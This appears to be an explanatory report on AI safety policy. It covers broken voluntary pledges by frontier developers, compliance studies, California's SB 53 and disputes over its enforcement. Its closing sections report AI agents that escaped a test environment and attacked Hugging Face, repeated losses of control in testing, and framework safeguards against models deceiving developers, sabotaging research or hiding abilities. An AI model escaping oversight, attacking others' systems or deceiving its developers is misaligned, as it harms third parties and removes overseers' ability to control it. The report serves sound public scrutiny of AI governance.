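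Later reactions mostly support Mowshowitz. Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed. Members of Congress who had asked Newsom for a veto wrote again on 19 August. They acknowledged the added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and AI investor, told KQED that "a bad bill is better than a very bad bill" but that this one still wouldn't make AI safer.

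The votes don't show much improvement in support either, since more senators opposed the final version than the earlier one. The campaign against the bill had grown between the two votes, so the amendments may still have prevented larger losses. The bill passed the Assembly with seven votes to spare, so the amendments saved it if eight of its supporters there would not have voted for the July draft, but nobody can check this.

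### What the veto says about a firmer position

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with Anthropic's remaining concerns. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to exempt more models, so Wiener could have granted all its requests without meeting Newsom's objection.

A plain endorsement from Anthropic might have made a difference if Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the bill were not his real ones. Alexander, relying partly on anonymous supporters of the bill, thought that Newsom had listened to wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021. If Newsom wanted to please them, a request to sign from a leading San Francisco AI company might have made that harder. But he had already been willing to disappoint many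 others. Alexander cites a poll, worded jointly by both sides, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 percent. Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer, had also backed it.

Amodei's qualified letter wasn't enough to prevent the veto, and it is unclear whether a stronger one would have been. Anthropic didn't give Wiener an endorsement, but opponents called for a boycott anyway, so the company still took much of the criticism that an endorsement would have brought.

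## Missed pledges and the studies that counted them, 2023 to 2025

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left voluntary commitments as the main check on frontier developers in the United States. Wiener had complained that such commitments rarely work out well for the public, and by the end of 2025 there was enough evidence to test his claim. Reporters and watchdog groups had accused several companies of breaking particular promises, and researchers had begun to score companies on whole sets of them.

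### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same week. According to Goldman (2024), the company planned to fold the team into its broader research.

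Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's safety team never got the promised resources, citing unnamed people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary of their account, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its share of computing power never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a short summary by daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

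Leike said some of this on the record. In a post on X quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities for quite some time". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, but he didn't give a figure, and outsiders can't see how OpenAI divides up its chips.

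The promise also had a number but no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have said in May 2024 that most of the computing power would come later and could still go to whoever took over the research. But it had just disbanded the team, which would have made that less believable.

### Testing by the UK's safety institute

At the end of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together to test new models before release (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). Britain's new AI Safety Institute (AISI, later renamed the AI Security Institute) would do the testing. Sunak said the public would no longer have to rely on companies "marking their own homework", but the deal was voluntary. Bracknell News reported that he expected "binding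 requirements" to become necessary.

It is much less clear what the companies themselves had agreed to. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the session's chair listed the companies present and wrote that they had "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and AI developers together, which is not a promise to hand over each new model.

In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the findings noted that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without leaving AISI any time to test it. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". AISI said it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies.

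The companies fell short of what Sunak announced, but nobody has produced a written commitment that they broke. They seem not to have corrected his description while it made them look good.

Access apparently improved, but in September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute before launch while giving comparable American organisations access. In *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, TNW said it had not verified the report and that Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. The FT called this the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute, which is hard to reconcile with Politico's account of Claude 3 unless the FT was counting only from when testing became routine. Either way, Anthropic was free to stop taking part at any time.

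### Two models without safety reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. Nine days later, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken its promises to the White House and at Seoul. Google published a model card in April.

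On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word in an open letter (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The letter, published by PauseAI (2025), cites Google's promises at Seoul to test models before deploying them, to be open about the testing, and to disclose "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part. The lawmakers called the Gemini 2.5 model card "minimal" and complained that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked the model.

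No one disputes the dates, so the evidence here is firmer than in either of the earlier cases. But the pledges set no deadline for a report, so Google can say that it kept its promise, though slowly. Its first excuse was poor, since a model poses the same risks whether or not the developer calls it experimental. Google's silence about outside testing is even harder to defend, because it could have said in April that the institute had tested the model, if that were true.

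The British government could not enforce these pledges. When an MP asked in July about Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, also without a system card. A spokesperson said the company would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

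Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on which version of the White House text applies. The July 2023 version almost certainly covers GPT-4.1, which was more powerful than GPT-4. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the scope that September, when more companies joined. The new version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best one. By April 2025 OpenAI probably had better models than GPT-4.1, so it may not have broken a pledge, though it certainly departed from its usual practice.

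### xAI's late framework

At the Seoul summit, xAI promised to publish a safety framework before the next one, in February 2025. That month it published a draft, which Model Republic describes as largely placeholders. It then set a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too, as The Midas Project noticed (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, which a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic called "reckless" (Fortune, 2025).

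xAI published a fuller framework in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. The company said it would deploy only models that lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models contradict what they appear to believe. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with misaligned behaviour that could cause a catastrophe, and said xAI had not replied to the criticism.

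A week after publishing the threshold, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the same benchmark. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Model Republic replied that losing control is arguably a bigger danger with such models, since they take actions on a computer as well as answer questions.

### Scoring the White House commitments

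A list of scandals can mislead because kept promises don't make news. Wang and colleagues instead checked all eight White House commitments for all 16 companies that had made them, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models or ran a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

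The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3), and Apple came last with 13.3.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent in Wang and colleagues' abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in their table of scores but is listed in their text among 11 companies with zero. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing to show that they protected their weights as promised.

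Companies may have taken security measures that they did not disclose. A company that keeps 90 percent of its promises but documents only 60 percent of those it keeps would score 54 percent, the same as one that keeps 54 percent and documents them all. If the documents are accurate, the score is therefore the minimum share of promises kept. Wang and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and that the companies never promised to publish most of this information.

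The companies did promise to publish reports on their models, so a missing report is itself a failure, at least for a model the pledge covered. The average score on this commitment was 64 percent. All 16 companies had published what their main model could do, which also helps them market it, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations.

Other parts of the rubric required a lot of judgement. The White House text, for example, commits companies to "protecting children" without saying how. Meta got the point for this commitment because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies scored an average of 92.2 percent for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically.

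Signing dates explain less of the difference in scores than one might expect. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what they promised. Apple had only five months, so it is harder to fault for its score.

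The rubric that ranked OpenAI first also left out promises made outside the White House commitments, so none of its 30 indicators measured whether a company had given its safety researchers the computing power it promised them.

### Checking the Seoul commitments

Seoul's central promise is easier to check, since a company either published a safety framework or didn't. Sixteen companies made the promise in May 2024 and four joined later. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the eight without one included all three Chinese signatories. Six of the eight were among the original 16, so joining late explains few of the missing frameworks.

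Companies did worse on stricter tests. When the deadline passed in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) checked whether they had met every part of the promise and found that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low. The researchers said this might be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

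### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table gives the overall results and those for three of the six areas. Scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0.

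| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
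| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C+ and xAI's from a D since the previous edition in December 2025, while Meta's had risen from a D. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

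A company could get a low grade in the index without having broken a promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. The reviewers graded companies against their own idea of responsible conduct, and other experts might be more lenient. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

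### From missed pledges to binding law

Advocates say that companies have had their chance to keep voluntary promises and that governments should now make those promises binding. Their argument holds only if companies broke their promises partly because doing so had few consequences, and if a law could change that.

xAI's framework is the best example. The promise had a date, much smaller companies kept it, and xAI paid no obvious price for being late. What it did next is also suggestive. It updated the framework on 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and xAI (2025) wrote that the new version complied with that law. A company that had missed a voluntary deadline by six months was ready for a legal one. This is a single case, and updating a framework is easier than writing one, but it is what one would expect if penalties matter.

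OpenAI's 20 percent promise was just as specific about the amount, and if Kahn's sources are right, the company fell far short of it. But this example does little to support the proposed frontier laws, because SB 1047 would not have required a company to devote a set share of its computing power to safety. At most, a law might have required OpenAI to publish the figure.

The disputes over UK testing and GPT-4.1 were largely about what the companies had promised. A statute would help, because legislators would have to define which models it covered and who could test them. Better pledges might help too, and Wang and colleagues recommend making them precise, suited to each company and open to public checking. They don't conclude that governments should legislate, and they note there is still little evidence on how well mandatory AI rules work compared with voluntary ones. However, the Seoul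 promise to publish a framework by February 2025 was already precise and easy to check, and eight of the 20 signatories had still not kept it ten months after the deadline.

Late compliance weakens the argument for law, because it suggests that bad publicity can partly replace fines. Google published its model card after weeks of criticism, although it may have intended to anyway. But people need a safety report most when a model comes out. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been dangerous, people could have misused it for weeks before the report appeared in April. A law could require the report on the day of release.

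An American law would also do little about many of the worst results. Most of the eight companies without a framework were based abroad, including Mistral in France and Samsung in South Korea, while the leading American developers had all published some kind of framework. Congress or California could regulate the foreign companies only through their business in the United States.

But their frameworks were often vague, and a law that only required companies to follow them would be vague too. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. Model Republic agrees that officials shouldn't write the technical details, but argues that the companies shouldn't either. It cites American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees the board,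 and no company writes the rules its own auditors apply.

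## SB 53, the law that made published safety policies enforceable, 2025 to early 2026

SB 53, Wiener's second frontier AI bill, left the companies to write their own safety policies but made it illegal to break them. California enacted it in September 2025. By then, Congress was closer to banning state AI laws than to passing its own AI law, and OpenAI had come to oppose the kind of federal rules it asked for in 2023.

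### Altman's second hearing and the moratorium

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, almost two years after he asked another Senate panel for a licensing agency. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules and that he wanted a single, light-touch federal framework.

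The licensing agency Altman had asked for in 2023 would have required prior approval. Cruz's question was loaded because it asked about heavy-handed rules, but Altman could have answered that he still wanted prior approval for the most powerful systems, and he didn't. He gave up on licensing as the systems he had wanted to license came closer. He had meant it for systems close to AGI, and in January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI.

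He may have had honest reasons. Chinese developers had become stronger competitors, and President Trump had no interest in licensing, so asking for it again would probably have been futile. But in March 2025, OpenAI had gone further than dropping the request by proposing to the White House that companies get relief from state AI laws in return for voluntarily working with the federal government on safety.

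The House voted for broader relief on 22 May. Its version of Trump's tax and spending bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and required nothing from the companies in exchange. Amodei attacked this moratorium in the New York Times on 5 June. He wanted Congress to make frontier developers disclose how they test their models, and accepted that such a law could then replace state ones. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

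Amodei's essay probably didn't decide the vote, because Republican governors and many state attorneys general had objected too. The essay is still good evidence about Anthropic, because its chief executive publicly opposed a measure that would have spared his company from state regulation. Congress considered preemption again that autumn, and 36 attorneys general objected in a letter that appears in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

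### From the working group's report to a bill

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts to advise him on frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had argued that SB 1047 would kill open-source AI. The recommendations in the group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, included more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes SB 53 as building on these recommendations.

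The report gave Wiener ideas for his bill and made a veto harder for Newsom to justify. The bill had started out with only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and the Senate had passed that version 37 to 0. Wiener added the duties on developers after the report came out, so if Newsom vetoed this bill too, he would be rejecting his own advisers' approach.

Legislators then narrowed the bill to reduce opposition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the result "very light-touch" and lists the changes since the committee had last approved it. The most important were these:

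| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Reportable incidents | Some categories did not require harm | Most require actual harm |
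| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General could adjust the definition | A state department makes recommendations to the Legislature |

Removing the audits fits least well with the working group's approach, which Anthropic described as "trust but verify". Without them, the state has to rely mostly on what companies publish, what employees report and what investigations uncover. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

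The Senate agreed to the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Assembly vote was 45 to 7, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026.

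### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, but most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

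A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, whether it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The law doesn't prescribe an approach. The committee reads it as requiring a company to explain "whether and how" it handles catastrophic risks.

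A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. If the rule had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish its safety results by the model's release instead of weeks later. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but Google would have struggled to describe a free public release that way. Whether GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", as OpenAI claimed, would have depended on how much computing it used, which is a definite figure even if outsiders don't know it.

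Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A developer can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and show the reports to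 directors every quarter. An employee who sues must show that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the whistleblowing.

The definition leaves out an engineer who works on something else and happens to learn of a rushed safety test. But SB 53 helps that engineer indirectly by making it illegal for large developers to break their published frameworks. Employees outside the definition can now report a violation under ordinary whistleblower law, which the "Right to Warn" signatories had found too narrow. Neither set of protections was written for employees who go to the press.

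The table sets SB 53 beside the bill Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size test, besides 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous | Yes | Only if the company's own framework has one |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
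| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Main penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computing, 30 percent for repeats, only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |

SB 53 is weaker in nearly every row, but the last row is mixed. SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their commitments, rather than mainly for causing harm, as SB 1047 would have. A company that skipped a safety test its framework promised could owe up to $1 million even if nothing went wrong, but the maximum would be the same if skipping the test led to a disaster. Victims could still sue under existing law, but SB 53 adds no liability of its own.

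### When a company weakens its own framework

Suppose a large developer commits in its framework not to release a model capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon until an outside laboratory has checked the safeguards. On 1 March the company deletes the outside check from the framework. This is a material change, so the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, by 31 March.

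The state cannot reject the change. The law sets no standard for the company's justification, so "our competitors don't do this" would presumably be enough. The company must still describe its approach to outside assessment in the new framework, but it can apparently state that it uses none.

The company could release its next model on 5 March, before publishing the new framework. It would have to state in that model's transparency report how far outside evaluators were involved, so readers would learn that nobody outside the company had checked the safeguards. But they might not learn until 31 March that the company had dropped a promise to have them checked. A court would have to decide whether an unpublished change can already excuse a company from following the framework on its website, so the company would be taking a legal risk by relying on the change.

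The Attorney General could sue if the company published the change late, gave a misleading reason for it, or had already released a model without the check on, say, 20 February, when the old promise still applied. He couldn't sue merely because the new framework was worse. SB 53 therefore lets a company weaken its safety policy but requires it to disclose the change. The voluntary system offered less, since a company could change a White House or Seoul commitment with no deadline for telling anyone.

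The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies concerned. Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate, $1 million is roughly eleven minutes of revenue, and the $10 million maximum in the earlier version of the bill is just under two hours. Even for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

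A fine of this size can't deter a company on its own when a rushed release is worth more. If an early launch raised Anthropic's revenue by 1 percent, the extra revenue would cover a $1 million fine in about 19 hours. Fines for several violations could add up because the limit applies to each one, but the law doesn't say how to count violations and doesn't impose a daily fine. Companies may care more about being found to have broken a safety law, which could worry customers, insurers and staff and help anyone suing them. The law depends heavily on those effects, which occur only if somebody notices the violation.

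### Who supported the bill before it passed

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, five days before the final vote and three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic wrote that without such a law, companies building more powerful models might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete.

Anthropic gave up less by endorsing SB 53 than it would have by endorsing SB 1047. It acknowledged that the bill would formalise practices it already followed. In 2024, legislators had refused five of its requests on SB 1047, and SB 53 met four of them. The bill had no identity checks for cloud customers, gave developers 15 days to report incidents, left contractors out of the new whistleblower rules, and excluded the federal government's lawful activity from catastrophic risk while dropping the catch-all category of harm. The fifth request, which concerned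 the broader whistleblower protection, was not met. SB 53 also didn't include the liability after a catastrophe that Anthropic had offered to accept.

But Anthropic asked for a stronger law at the same time. It wanted companies to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and said regulators should be able to update the rules. Legislators had just removed the Attorney General's power to update one of the bill's definitions, so on this last point Anthropic was asking for more than the sponsors had managed to keep. It was also the only frontier developer the committee listed as a supporter.

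OpenAI's position was less clear. On 12 August its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom to argue for harmonised rules, without mentioning SB 53 by name. He proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so it would have been exempt from any requirements SB 53 added. Since the federal agreements were voluntary, California would also have been accepting voluntary commitments in place of its own law.

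The final bill included a small part of what OpenAI had proposed. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules on incident reporting that are at least as strict as California's, and developers can then follow those rules instead. Unlike OpenAI's version, this option covers only incident reports, and a developer that chooses it and then breaks the federal rules also breaks California's law.

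Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls it a law that OpenAI had opposed. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said in October 2025 that the company had not opposed it and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards. The committee's summary of positions supports Kwon's statement in a narrow sense, since it doesn't name OpenAI among the opponents. But OpenAI also asked the governor for an exemption it already qualified for, which was an attempt to avoid the law.

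Trade associations opposed the bill more openly. The committee recorded the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless the bill was amended. The last of these represents Google and Meta, among others, so neither company had to oppose the bill in its own name, although a member doesn't necessarily agree with everything its association does. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments.

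Companies praised SB 53 more readily after Newsom signed it. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path to harmonisation with the federal government, and Meta called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation. These statements came too late to help the bill pass, so they are much weaker evidence of what the companies wanted than an endorsement five days before the vote. They did make it a little harder for the companies to claim later that the law was unworkable.

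### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

On 10 October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. The subpoena demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He was lobbying those legislators to pass SB 53 at the time.

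OpenAI issued the subpoena in its court fight with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the company's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to suggest that Musk was behind them all. He said Musk did not fund Encode. He also said OpenAI's separate questions to Encode about its funders and its contacts with Musk might have been defensible if the company had stopped there.

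Kwon replied publicly that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, so OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk. He called the subpoena a routine step in litigation and said OpenAI had not brought a separate legal action against Calvin or Encode.

NBC News found that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI, including Encode, had received subpoenas. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had talked to about its restructuring. He said that if the company had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have said he wished Musk did. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

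Kwon had a good case for asking about Encode's funding, because an organisation that enters a lawsuit on one side can expect questions about its connection with that side. He had a much weaker case for requesting Calvin's conversations with legislators, which had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI could restructure. The subpoenas don't prove that OpenAI was trying to stop SB 53, and the bill passed anyway. But a tiny nonprofit like Encode has to spend money and time answering a subpoena, and a legislator or former employee who heard that OpenAI was asking for such messages might reasonably have hesitated to send more.

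### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

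OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had failed to comply with its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

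Calvin thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have either updated its plan before the release or admitted that it didn't follow it. The Midas Project also doubted the claim about autonomy. OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks, and the company admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement.

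OpenAI could easily lose the argument over the wording even if it acted honestly. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but its penalty for not following a framework has no such exception. Good faith would mostly affect the size of the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation. OpenAI could win if a court found the framework ambiguous and accepted the company's interpretation. That would give every developer a reason to write vaguely, since vague promises are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues had already criticised many frameworks as vague.

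OpenAI needed only to revise the framework before the release and publish its reasons to avoid the dispute. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He had a quarrel with OpenAI over the subpoena, but anyone could check his argument against the company's published documents.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it had announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex by late November 2026. Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, but his investigation of xAI was about non-consensual sexual images, which SB 53 doesn't address.

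### A lawsuit under older laws

In July 2026, a much more serious incident exposed a gap in the law. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 didn't cover the attack and that Wiener thought this was a mistake.

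The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without causing harm, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Hundreds of agents could therefore break into another company's computers without the incident clearly having to be reported. Just before it passed the bill, the Legislature limited some categories to incidents with actual harm.

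Bonta opened an investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. He said developers that fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable" (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

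On 16 November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

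These accusations sound a lot like violations of SB 53, but the complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, less than the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, though, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

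Under the older laws, a court can order a company to change how it works, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for. If Bonta wins, a judge could tell OpenAI how to secure its tests, whereas SB 53 on its own would let Bonta collect a fine for breaking a framework that OpenAI could then rewrite. The Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 might in principle support a similar case.

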